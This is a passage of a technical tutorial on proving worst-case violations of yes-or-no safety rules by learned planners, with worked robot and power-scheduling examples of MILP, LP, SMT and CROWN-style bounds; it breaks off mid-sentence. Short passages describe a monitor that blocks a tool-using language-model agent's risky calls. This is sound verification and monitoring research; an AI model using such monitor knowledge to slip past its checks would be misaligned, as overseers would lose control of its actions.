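# Certifying the worst-case violation of binary safety constraints by learned planners

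## Learned planners, yes-or-no safety rules and what a certificate proves

A learned planner is a trained model that takes a description of a situation and returns one or more discrete actions, such as "turn left" or "start generator 12". The machine-learning literature usually calls it a policy. A binary safety constraint is a yes-or-no rule that a choice of actions either satisfies or breaks. To certify a planner is to prove a limit on how badly it can break its rules in any of a stated set of situations. The methods come from neural network verification, where researchers have worked mostly on image classifiers and continuous controllers, so some results apply directly to discrete planners and others must be adapted.

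For example, suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, share a corridor wide enough for one. A planner sends them instructions x_A and x_B, each either 1 for "enter" or 0 for "wait". The rule that the robots may not both enter is then x_A + x_B ≤ 1. Of the four possible pairs of instructions, only (1, 1) breaks it.

### Three kinds of planner

The simplest planners select one action per step. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function from observations to actions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that reads distances from a laser sensor and goes forward, left or right. The safety rule forbids the robot from choosing "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, whatever small errors the sensor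 makes.

Other planners set many on/off decisions at once. The standard example is unit commitment, which means deciding which power stations run in which hours. Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment*, trained a network to turn forecasts of demand, sun and wind into a schedule for 51 generators over 72 hours, a total of 3,672 yes-or-no decisions in one pass. The rules make these decisions depend on one another. For example, a generator that starts has to stay on for a minimum number of consecutive periods, a constraint that *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) also includes in its version of the problem.

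The third kind of planner is a language-model agent that calls tools, where each discrete action is a command to a terminal, a file system or an outside service. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that emails contracts to a vendor and might attach a confidential file by mistake. A separate program, the monitor, intercepts each proposed call and allows or blocks it according to a written policy. The guarantee concerns the record of tool calls and the data that flowed through them. Unlike most certificates for the other two kinds of planner, it does not rest on an analysis of the model's weights.

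### From scores to actions

A neural network outputs real numbers, called scores, and a final step turns them into choices. Much of the difficulty of certification comes from that step.

Verification tools handle ReLU networks best. Each hidden unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function max(z, 0), which turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive values unchanged. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a very small example, a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1). Stacking such units gives a piecewise linear function, made of flat pieces joined at creases, and this shape makes exact reasoning possible. The generator network of Za'ter and colleagues, however, is a transformer. Marzari and colleagues count transformers among the open problems because their attention layers are not piecewise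 linear.

For the corridor, let the single input t be the number of seconds by which robot A reaches the entrance before robot B, negative if B comes first. Two hidden units compute h₁ = max(t, 0) and h₂ = max(−t, 0). The scores are

score A = h₁ − 3h₂ + 0.03
score B = h₂ − 3h₁ + 0.03

and a robot enters if its score is above 0. This is a sensible-looking planner: whoever arrives first goes, and the score of the late robot falls steeply.

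| t (seconds) | score A | score B | instructions | rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.03 | −5.97 | A enters, B waits | satisfied |
| −1 | −2.97 | 1.03 | A waits, B enters | satisfied |
| 0.011 | 0.041 | −0.003 | A enters, B waits | satisfied |
| 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.003 | both enter | broken |

Between the last two rows, the input changes by 0.002 seconds and score B changes by 0.006. This flips the instruction to B from 0 to 1 and breaks the constraint. Because the constraint is either satisfied or broken, a small input change cannot produce a small violation. A guarantee that the scores change smoothly with the input is therefore not enough by itself. The proof must establish which side of the threshold each score is on for every input in question.

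Thresholds are the usual last step where many decisions come out together. *Learning to Fix* (2026), another paper on unit commitment, gives 0.5 as the common choice when the network's outputs are probabilities. Suppose a generator must run at least three hours once started, and its hourly probabilities are 0.20, 0.90, 0.80, 0.51 and 0.10. The schedule is off, on, on, on, off, which is legal. Lower the 0.51 to 0.49 and the generator shuts down after two hours. (The paper also considers two thresholds instead of one, with everything between them left for a conventional solver to decide.)

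A planner that selects one action among several normally applies an argmax, which returns the index of the largest score. The laser-guided robot goes forward exactly when "forward" outscores both turns, so its safety rule requires the larger of the two turning scores to exceed the forward score. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Albarghouthi describes instead select the action with the lowest score. One property that researchers have checked on them is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and certain speed conditions are met. Another action could still score lower, so this property alone doesn't determine which action the aircraft takes.

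Thresholds can also discard information that the rule needs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe an agent about to send text that depends on two earlier messages. A classifier puts the chance that one message is sensitive at 45% and the other at 25%. With a threshold of 50% on each message, both count as harmless and the text is sent. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

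### Testing and proof

Testing the corridor planner on random inputs can miss the cases where both robots enter. Suppose a tester draws the arrival gap t uniformly at random between −5 and 5 seconds. Both robots enter only when t is strictly between −0.01 and 0.01, which is 0.2% of the range. A hundred tests have about an 82% chance of missing this band entirely, and a thousand tests still have about a 14% chance.

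Testing works better when earlier results guide the choice of new test cases. Mazouni and colleagues review methods that use genetic algorithms to evolve test cases, keeping those that come closest to failure. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, classify this kind of search as falsification, which is good at finding bugs but gives weaker assurance than verification. A single counterexample, an input on which the planner breaks a rule, proves that the planner can violate that rule, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the planner safe, because it may have missed a failing input.

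A certificate closes that gap with a proof that covers all the inputs together, which no number of test runs could do because there are infinitely many inputs. When A arrives at least half a second before B, t lies between 0.5 and 5. Then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at least 0.5, so score B is at most −3 × 0.5 + 0.03 = −1.47, and robot B waits in every one of these cases. The same argument with the names exchanged covers the cases where B arrives at least half a second before A.

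A proof's input region is the set of inputs it covers, and the worst-case violation, V*, is the planner's largest violation in that region. The corridor planner has V* = 0 over gaps of at least half a second, but V* = 1 over all gaps from −5 to 5, even though the average violation for a uniformly random gap is only 0.002.

Za'ter and colleagues show a predicted schedule that agrees with the reference solution in 98.7% of its entries but is unusable because it breaks minimum running and resting times. Without repair, the network's schedules were feasible in under a third of the 500 test instances. The complete pipeline, which repairs the schedule and passes it to a conventional solver, reached 100%, but that figure covers only the tested instances. If 500 independent draws from a population all pass, the usual 95% confidence bound on that population's failure rate is about 0.6%. This bound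 means little once the inputs come from a different population, as they often do for planners. Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy's own actions shape the situations it meets later, so the mix of inputs in deployment can drift away from the mix in the tests. A worst-case bound doesn't depend on the mix, provided that the inputs stay within the region it covers.

Worst-case analysis treats a planner that fails on one input in a billion the same as one that fails on half of them, so some researchers measure the size of the failing set instead. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method that divides the input region into smaller and smaller boxes and reports the share of the region on which the planner breaks its rule. For the corridor, that share is 0.2%. Whether 0.2% is tolerable depends on how often near-simultaneous arrivals happen and how serious a collision would be, neither of which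 can be determined from the network.

A certificate also covers only the rule as written. A planner that tells both robots to wait forever satisfies the corridor rule. Albarghouthi is among those who think that specification, deciding what to prove, is harder than proving it.

### Sound and complete methods

If the two constants in the corridor planner are changed from +0.03 to −0.03, A enters only if t is above 0.03 and B only if t is below −0.03. The two then never enter together, so V* = 0 over the whole range from −5 to 5. When they arrive within 0.03 seconds of each other, both wait, which delays them but breaks no rule.

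A quick method bounds each quantity separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 5, so each score can be at most 5 − 0.03 = 4.97. Since both upper limits are positive, this calculation does not rule out both robots entering, and the resulting upper bound on the violation is 1. This bound is correct but useless, because the method ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never positive at the same time.

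A more careful method splits the problem at t = 0. If t ≥ 0, h₂ is 0 and score B is at most −0.03. If t ≤ 0, h₁ is 0 and score A is at most −0.03. In each case one robot waits, so the worst-case violation is exactly 0.

Both methods are sound: the upper bound they report is never below V*. Only the splitting method is also complete, which means that, given enough time, it returns V* itself or settles the yes-or-no question. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, put the definitions in terms of answers. A verifier can return true, false or unknown; it is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. For safety, soundness is the one that can't be given up. An incomplete method may reject a good planner, while an unsound one may approve a planner that sends both robots into the corridor. (Their paper's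 main point is that these proofs concern a network computed with exact real numbers, and the rounding in actual hardware is another matter.)

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the field's annual contest, which reflect the same priorities. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that breaks the property when they run the network on it. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

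Much of this methodology also applies to planners that select one action per step. Proving that a classifier still labels a photograph "dog" after small changes to the image is formally the same as proving that a robot still chooses "left" under small sensor errors. Marzari and colleagues report comparisons of standard verifiers on discrete-action ReLU policies. A rule that links hundreds of on/off decisions is further from what these tools were designed to handle.

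### The solvers in brief

The quick method above is a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the planner can do and some things it can't, so its maximum is an upper bound on V*. One example is enough to show how most of the standard kinds of solver differ. Three robots are at a junction, no two may enter together, and the problem is to find how many can enter at once.

A linear program (LP) maximises a linear function under linear inequalities, and its variables may take fractional values. Computers solve very large LPs quickly. At the junction, the LP solution assigns one half to each robot, which satisfies all three pairwise rules and gives a maximum of 1.5.

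A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It gives the right answer, 1. Solvers usually find it by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, as at t = 0 in the corridor, and discards any case that its relaxed bound rules out.

A semidefinite program (SDP) is a linear program over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix has entries that represent products such as x₁x₂, which indicate whether two robots enter together. At this junction, the SDP also gives 1. It is still a relaxation, typically tighter than a plain LP and slower to solve.

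A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes arithmetic conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not" and decides whether any values satisfy the combined condition. For the corridor, it checks whether some t between −5 and 5 makes both scores positive. With the original planner, it returns a counterexample such as t = 0. With the altered constants, it proves that no such t exists.

The survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) explains that SMT and MILP methods are sound and complete because they encode the network exactly. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that methods that over-approximate the network's possible outputs scale better but are not complete. Albarghouthi treats the SMT problem for linear arithmetic as equivalent to MILP. This problem is NP-complete, so every known exact algorithm can take exponential time on some inputs, though good solvers can still solve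 many large problems.

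## Writing the worst-case violation as an optimisation problem

Before any of these solvers can work on a planner, someone has to turn the safety question into a quantity to maximise. Let x be the planner's input, X the input region, and a(x) the list of decisions, each 0 or 1, that the planner returns for x. Give each rule a positive weight. The violation function v(a) adds up the weights of the rules that the decisions a break, and the worst-case violation is

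V* = max over x in X of v(a(x)).

If every weight is 1, v is the number of broken rules. Unequal weights are useful when some failures are worse than others. For example, a collision might count 10 and a blocked doorway 1. A planner with n yes-or-no outputs has at most 2ⁿ possible answers, so v takes finitely many values and the maximum always exists, even though a(x) jumps whenever a score crosses its threshold.

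### Rules as formulas

Solvers need v written as an arithmetic expression. For mutual exclusion, v can be the product a₁a₂, which equals 1 when both robots enter the corridor and 0 otherwise. *Quantum Bridge Analytics I* (Glover, Kochenberger and Du, 2018) gives similar formulas for other common rules on two decisions.

| Rule | As an equation or inequality | Violation (0 if kept, 1 if broken) |
|---|---|---|
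| not both | a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 | a₁a₂ |
| at least one | a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1 | 1 − a₁ − a₂ + a₁a₂ |
| exactly one | a₁ + a₂ = 1 | 1 − a₁ − a₂ + 2a₁a₂ |
| if the first, then the second | a₁ ≤ a₂ | a₁ − a₁a₂ |
| both the same | a₁ = a₂ | a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂ |

Their tutorial is about quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO), the problem of choosing 0/1 values that minimise a quadratic function. They multiply each formula by a large constant and add it to the objective, so that the optimiser avoids plans that break the rule. Certification instead maximises the same formulas to find the worst violation the planner can produce. Most of the formulas still work when maximised, but some do not.

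"At most one of three" becomes a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃, which is quadratic. It counts pairs, so two active decisions give 1 and three give 3. Whoever writes the rule decides whether three robots in a junction count as one violation or three. The choice changes the size of V* but not whether V* is zero. *A QUBO Formulation for the Generalized LinkedIn Queens and Takuzu/Tango Game* (2024) similarly uses (s − k)² for "exactly k", where s is the number of active decisions, so a plan that is off by two scores 4.

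For general inequalities such as "at most k", *Quantum Optimization in Loc(Q)ation Science* (2026) describes adding a whole-number slack variable that takes up the unused room and turns the inequality into an equation. This causes trouble when the solver maximises the penalty instead of minimising it. Suppose at most two of four robots may charge at once, and none is charging, so the plan is legal. With s robots charging and slack r, the penalty is (s + r − 2)². A minimising solver sets r = 2 and gets 0, but a maximising solver can set r = 0 and report a violation of 4.

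A binary variable b that equals 1 when the rule is broken avoids the problem. The constraint (k + 1)b ≤ s allows b to be 1 only if at least k + 1 decisions are active. Because the solver is maximising, it sets b to 1 whenever it can.

A clause is a list of statements joined by "or", so a plan breaks it only by making every statement false. Take the generator that must run for at least three hours once started. If it is off in hour 1 and on in hour 2, it must still be on in hour 4. The violation is (1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₄), which equals 1 for the illegal schedule off, on, on, off, off. This product is cubic rather than quadratic, but maximising a 0/1 variable b under the linear constraints b ≤ 1 − a₁, b ≤ a₂ and b ≤ 1 − a₄ gives the same maximum.

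Rules for tool-using agents have this form too. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which an agent's text depends on earlier messages. The violation for one message is the product of three 0-or-1 variables: whether the agent sends the text, whether the text depends on the message, and whether the message is sensitive. The rule covers every earlier message in the conversation, so it expands into one such product per message.

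### Squares and signs

Every yes-or-no variable a satisfies a² = a, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Glover and colleagues use this identity to write a linear term such as 3a as 3a², so that a quadratic violation function fits into a single matrix of coefficients with the linear terms on its diagonal. Semidefinite relaxations start by writing the requirement that a decision be yes or no as the quadratic equation a² = a, which is equivalent because 0 and 1 are its only real solutions.

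Some rules look simpler with values of +1 and −1. Setting s = 2a − 1 turns 1 into +1 and 0 into −1, and the identity becomes s² = 1. Substituting a = (1 + s)/2 into the formula for "both the same" gives

a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂ = (1 − s₁s₂)/2,

which is 0 when the signs agree and 1 when they differ. Mutual exclusion gets longer: a₁a₂ = (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)/4. Nothing changes except the notation, so people use whichever version is shorter.

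### The planner's choice as inequalities

The formulas so far describe the rules but not the planner. The solver also needs constraints that tie each of the planner's decisions to the score that determines it.

Suppose a decision a is 1 when its score t exceeds a threshold θ, and suppose t always lies between two known numbers, lo and hi, with θ in between. Two linear inequalities express the link:

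t ≤ θ + (hi − θ)a
t ≥ θ − (θ − lo)(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first inequality forces t ≤ θ and the second reduces to t ≥ lo, which already holds. With a = 1, the second forces t ≥ θ and the first reduces to t ≤ hi, which also already holds. This is the big-M method, named after the large constant that makes an inequality redundant. Each ReLU unit can be encoded similarly with its own 0/1 variable. The problem is then a MILP that maximises v(a) over the inputs in X, subject to the network's equations and these inequalities.

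For a planner that selects one action among several, "the planner chooses action i" means that tᵢ ≥ tⱼ for every other action j. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for trained controllers of computer networks. One of them is Pensieve, which picks one of six bitrates for the next few seconds of a video. A rule might require that a small change in the measured network conditions never moves the bitrate by more than two levels. Zangooei and colleagues run two copies of the controller, one on the original input and one on the changed input, and give the solver a separate problem for each of the 12 ordered pairs of actions that the rule forbids. The planner violates the rule if and only if at least one of these problems has a solution.

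This works because the cited controllers have only 6 to 30 actions. A schedule with 3,672 on/off decisions has 2³⁶⁷² possible values, which is too many to run a separate query for each forbidden schedule, so the decisions have to be variables in the optimisation.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2019) shows how to do that for an argmax, in a paper on networks that generate text one token at a time. It introduces a variable m for the largest score and a 0/1 variable aᵢ for each option, with these constraints:

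m ≥ tᵢ for every i
m ≤ tᵢ + (hi − loᵢ)(1 − aᵢ) for every i
a₁ + a₂ + … = 1

Here loᵢ is a lower bound on tᵢ, and hi is the largest of the upper bounds. If the scores are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, all known to lie between −1 and 1, then m must be at least 0.4. Setting a₂ = 1 would require m ≤ 0.1, which is impossible, and a₃ = 1 fails for the same reason. So a₁ must be 1, and the other two constraints are then too loose to affect m.

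Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead append to the network a layer whose output is negative if the planner chooses a given action and positive if it doesn't. For example, the output could be the highest score among the other actions minus the given action's score. They then bound this output over a box of inputs. If the upper bound is below 0, the planner always chooses the action in that box, and if the lower bound is above 0, it never does. If 0 lies between the bounds, they split the box in two and repeat the check on each half.

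All the inequalities above include equality, so when a score is exactly 0 the solver may set the decision to either 0 or 1. For example, if both constants of 0.03 in the corridor planner were 0, two robots arriving at exactly the same moment would both score 0. A robot enters only if its score is above 0, so both would wait, and the true V* is 0. The encoding also allows both to enter in this case, so it returns 1. This error is safe because it overstates the violation, and running the planner on the claimed counterexample exposes it. Requiring a score of at least 0.000001 before a decision counts as 1 would remove the false alarm, but the method would no longer be sound, because it would miss any real violation that depends on a score between 0 and 0.000001.

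### Planners that choose at random

Some trained planners output probabilities and draw an action from them. Zangooei and colleagues note that, once deployed, these planners usually take the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. The encodings above apply unchanged to planners that do this.

If the planner still samples its actions, V* as defined here is of little use. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities is the softmax, pᵢ = exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ), which gives every action a positive probability. V* is then the violation caused by the worst action on the list, whatever the network has learned. A more useful quantity is the largest expected violation, the maximum over X of Σᵢ pᵢ(x)v(i), where v(i) is the violation that action i causes.

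*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) solves two MILPs per action to find the lowest and highest score the action can have over a region, then uses these ranges to bound each action's probability. Suppose "forward" always scores between −2 and −1, while "left" and "right" each score between 1 and 2. The probability of going forward is highest when "forward" scores −1 and the other two score 1, which gives about 6.3%. The network may never produce those three scores together, so 6.3% is an upper bound that may exceed the true maximum.

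Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, treat the expectation directly. They consider image classifiers for which some mistakes matter more than others. In a self-driving car, confusing a dog with a cat may be acceptable, but confusing a tree with another car is not. They require that the expected severity not exceed a limit ε. Multiplying through by the softmax denominator, which is positive, gives Σⱼ exp(tⱼ)(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0, where dⱼ is the severity of answer j. For a planner, dⱼ would be the violation caused by action j.

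### Two small planners

Two planners small enough to solve by hand are useful for comparing methods.

**Example A** has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and one score:

t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The planner takes an unsafe action if the score t exceeds a threshold θ, so the violation is 1 if t > θ and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 + 0 = 1 at (0, 1), 1 + 1 = 2 at (1, 0), and 2 + 0 = 2 at (1, 1). No input gives a score above 2, so the worst-case violation V* is 1 for any threshold below 2 and 0 for a threshold of 2 or more. The planner is therefore safe with θ = 2.5, but a method certifies this only if it gives an upper bound on t of at most 2.5.

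**Example B** has three robots on a one-lane loop. Robot i travels clockwise (sᵢ = +1) or anticlockwise (sᵢ = −1), and every pair of robots with different directions counts as one violation, because they will meet head-on. The violation function is

v = (1 − s₁s₂)/2 + (1 − s₁s₃)/2 + (1 − s₂s₃)/2.

If all three robots agree, v = 0. Otherwise one robot disagrees with the other two, and v = 2. Example B is the max-cut problem for a triangle. The max-cut problem is to split points into two groups so that as many linked pairs as possible are separated, and Glover and colleagues write it with the same pairwise formula.

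The planner in Example B has a single input x and gives the robots the scores x + 0.2, x and x − 0.2. A robot goes clockwise if its score is above 0. At x = 0.1 the scores are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, so the third robot goes the other way and v = 2. So V* = 2 over the region from −1 to 1. Over the region from 0.3 to 1, the lowest score any robot can get is 0.1, so all three go clockwise and V* = 0.

### Three different questions

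People ask at least three questions about violations: whether V* is zero, how large V* is, and what share of the inputs leads to a violation. These questions take different amounts of work to answer.

To check whether V* is zero, verification tools usually work with a real-valued margin rather than a count. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes a rule of the form "this weighted sum of the outputs, plus a constant, is at most 0" and maximises the left-hand side. If the maximum is above 0, the input that reaches it is a counterexample, while any upper bound at or below 0 proves the rule. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) flips the sign and minimises a "satisfaction function", which is at least 0 exactly when the property holds. For the original corridor planner, a suitable margin is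 the smaller of the two scores. Its maximum is 0.03, reached when the robots arrive together.

A margin of 0.03 measures how far the scores are past the threshold. It doesn't give the number of broken rules, which is what V* measures for a planner with many rules. When the weights are whole numbers, a yes-or-no solver can still find V* by repeatedly checking whether the violation can reach a given value, such as 5. With ten equally weighted rules, V* has eleven possible values, and halving the range each time takes at most four checks.

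As with the corridor planner, the share of violating inputs is a poor guide to V*. In Example A, the unsafe action fires on about 31% of the square if the threshold is 1 and on about 2.6% if it is 1.9, yet V* = 1 in both cases. If the action fired at t ≥ 2 instead, it would fire only along the edge x₁ = 1, which has no area, so the share would be 0% but V* would still be 1. For controllers whose actions sometimes misfire, Bacci and Parker similarly treat finding the worst failure probability over a set of starting states as a separate problem from finding the subset where that probability is below a given limit.

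Measuring the share exactly is generally the hardest of the three. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while an approximate method called PREMAP covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. The faster method suits someone who wants to know roughly where a planner fails, but the missing 9.2% would matter to anyone hoping to certify the remaining inputs as safe.

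### Bounds from below and above

Few methods compute V* directly for a large planner. Most produce a number on one side of it:

L ≤ V* ≤ U.

The lower bound L comes from running the planner. If it breaks rules of total weight 3 on any input in X, then V* is at least 3. Qin and colleagues describe the standard search for such inputs, which moves x step by step in the direction that increases the violation and returns it to X whenever it leaves. This can't work on v itself, because v is constant except for jumps at thresholds, so the search has to use the scores instead.

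*Knowing When to Stop* faces the same difficulty with the length of a network's output, which is also a whole number. Its search lowers the score of the end-of-output token relative to the other tokens. On an image captioner that reads rows of one to three digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 turned the reading "6, 1" into "6, 1, 1". On a translation model, random search found an output of 312 tokens where the original sequence had 6. The worst case there is therefore at least 312 tokens, but the search does not give an upper bound.

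The upper bound U comes from a relaxation. If the operator can tolerate a violation of 2 and U is 2 or less, the planner passes, whatever the exact value of V*. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the same logic at run time. Their monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that a tool call breaks the policy, and if the bound is within the permitted risk, so is the true probability. A loose bound makes the monitor block harmless calls. If L equals U, V* is known exactly. If the tolerated level lies between L and U, deciding whether the planner passes requires finding a worse input or a tighter relaxation.

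If the weights are whole numbers, V* must be a whole number too, so the upper bound U can be tightened just by rounding it down. The linear program's bound of 1.5 for the three-robot junction rounds down to 1, which is the correct answer. Similarly, a bound of 0.97 is enough to prove that V* = 0.

Sometimes the possible values are further apart. In Example B, v is either 0 or 2, so any bound below 2 proves that the robots always agree. With one rule of weight 2 and another of weight 5, the possible totals are 0, 2, 5 and 7, so a bound of 4.9 rounds down to 2. Rounding doesn't apply to quantities that vary continuously, such as the score t in Example A, a margin or an expected violation. U must also be reliable, since a solver may print 0.9999999 because of a small numerical error when the bound is really 1.

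### Where an upper bound loses precision

An upper bound can be too high because the relaxation allows scores that the network never produces, or because it allows combinations of decisions that no real plan could contain, such as half a robot entering a junction. Qin and colleagues separate these two sources. Their method relaxes each hidden unit of the network independently, and it also relaxes the specification, which usually involves several outputs at once. They tested it on image classifiers and on a learned model of a pendulum whose energy, a quadratic function, should never increase. Pairwise rules such as a₁a₂ are also quadratic, so the method should work for planners too, but they did not test it on decisions made by thresholding.

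Example A isolates the error due to the network. It has one action and one rule, so the only difficulty is bounding two ReLU units that share the same inputs. In Example B, the scores are just x plus a constant, so the error is due to the constraint, and the hard part is how the three directions combine.

Over the region from 0.3 to 1 in Example B, the planner sends every robot clockwise and its V* is 0. An analysis that leaves out the planner and checks all eight combinations of directions gives a maximum of 2. This is the exact maximum of the violation function, with no relaxation of the constraint, so a tighter treatment of the constraint could not lower it. The junction involves no network, so only a better treatment of the rules can close the gap there.

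## Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation replaces every nonlinear part of the problem with linear inequalities that the actual values always satisfy. The nonlinear parts are the ReLU units in the network and products such as a₁a₂ in the rules.

### Intervals, one layer at a time

Interval propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity. The highest value of a weighted sum uses each input's upper limit where the weight is positive and its lower limit where the weight is negative. The lowest value does the reverse. A ReLU then raises any negative limit to 0. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, write the step for a whole layer as

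new l = W₊l + W₋u
new u = W₊u + W₋l

where l and u are the lists of lower and upper limits, W₊ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to 0, and W₋ is the matrix with its positive entries set to 0. Any constants are added afterwards.

Example A comes from the same paper. Its two sums, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, both lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 2, and the interval bound on the score t is 4. This exceeds the true maximum of 2 because the method allows x₂ to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second at the same time.

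With more layers, the error feeds into later errors. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give a small network with two hidden layers:

p = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), q = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)
r = ReLU(4p − 2q), s = ReLU(2p + q)
output f = s − 2r

Here x₁ lies between −2 and 2, and x₂ between −1 and 3. Interval propagation puts p between 0 and 7 and q between 0 and 18, then r between 0 and 28 and s between 0 and 32. This gives an output range of −56 to 32, while the exact range is −33 to about 18.9.

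### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose a unit computes y = max(z, 0) and z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then y = z, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0, so no approximation is necessary. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the triangle relaxation allows any y with

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The boundary of the last inequality is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three inequalities enclose a triangle of area |l|u/2, a rough measure of how much error the unit can introduce. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, rank undecided units by this area when choosing which to relax and which to keep exact.

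Replacing the ReLUs with the triangles turns maximising the score into a linear program. In Example A, both units have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper lines are y₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and y₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1. The linear program's maximum is 3, reached for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Both sums equal 1 there, so the ReLUs would each output 1, but the triangles allow 1.5 each.

If the planner takes its unsafe action when t exceeds 3.5, the LP proves that the planner never takes it, but the interval bound of 4 is too loose to prove this. If the threshold is 2.5, neither method can prove that the planner is safe, even though it is.

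The LP is much less reliable on some trained networks than on others. Raghunathan and colleagues tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, allowing each pixel to change by 0.1. On a network trained to suit this kind of LP, it failed to certify 22% of 1,000 test images. On two networks trained in other ways, it failed on 97% and 100%, although a direct search found misclassified inputs for only 15% and 9% of the images. They attribute the difference to undecided units: a typical input made 20% of the hidden units switch in the first network, but 75% in one of the others. Each LP took about five minutes on a four-core computer.

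### Working backwards through the network

Most current tools avoid a general LP solver. They start from the output and substitute backwards until only the inputs remain. CROWN is the best-known family of these methods. In Example A, the score is

t = y₁ + y₂.

Both outputs have positive weight, so an upper bound on t can use their upper lines:

t ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1).

Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives

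t ≤ x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. The input x₂ has cancelled out, which could not happen with intervals, because an interval records nothing about which inputs produced it.

Every LP has a dual problem, which is to find the sum of constraints that gives the smallest upper bound on the objective. Any valid sum gives an upper bound, and the smallest one equals the LP's maximum. The backward pass computed one such sum by adding the two upper lines and the constraint x₁ ≤ 1. Since the LP reaches 3, no other sum can give a smaller upper bound here.

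In larger networks, some lower bounds have a slope that can be chosen. When an output y has negative weight, an upper bound on the score needs a lower bound on y, and y ≥ αz is valid for every slope α from 0 to 1. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient steps, and it can stop at any time because every slope in this range gives a sound bound.

In the two-layer network above, r has negative weight in the output f = s − 2r. With α = 0, the term −2r is at most 0. The input to s is never negative, so s equals 2p + q exactly. Replacing p and q by their upper lines then gives

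f ≤ 0.405x₁ + 3.738x₂ + 12.262,

which is at most about 24.3. Choosing α = 1 instead would give 90. The best slope is about 0.024 and gives 23.9. If the interval limits on the hidden units stay fixed, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | lower limit on f | upper limit on f |
|---|---|---|
| intervals | −56 | 32 |
| backward pass, all slopes 0 | −42 | 24.3 |
| backward pass, best slopes (equal to the triangle LP) | −40.7 | 23.9 |
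| exact | −33 | 18.9 |

Backward passes can also compute the limits on the hidden units. For example, the interval method gives an upper limit of 28 on the input to r, and a backward pass with a well-chosen slope lowers it to 24.5. Tighter limits make smaller triangles, so they usually improve the final bound.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the running time of one backward pass to that of an ordinary gradient calculation. These bounds are useful inside branch and bound because a graphics processor can run passes for tens of thousands of sub-regions at once.

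Rules that contain "or" need care. The corridor rule, for example, holds if robot A or robot B waits. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, bounds each alternative separately and accepts the rule if one of them holds throughout the region. In the corridor planner with constants of −0.03, no single robot waits at every arrival gap from −5 to 5 seconds, so a single pass can't prove the rule. Splitting the region at 0 solves this. So does bounding the sum of the two scores, −2h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.06, although the user has to think of that sum. Neither hidden unit can be negative, so the sum is at most −0.06 and the two scores can't both be positive.

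### Products and clauses

For the rules, the standard relaxation replaces a product a₁a₂ with a new variable w and four linear inequalities, named after McCormick. When both decisions lie between 0 and 1, they are

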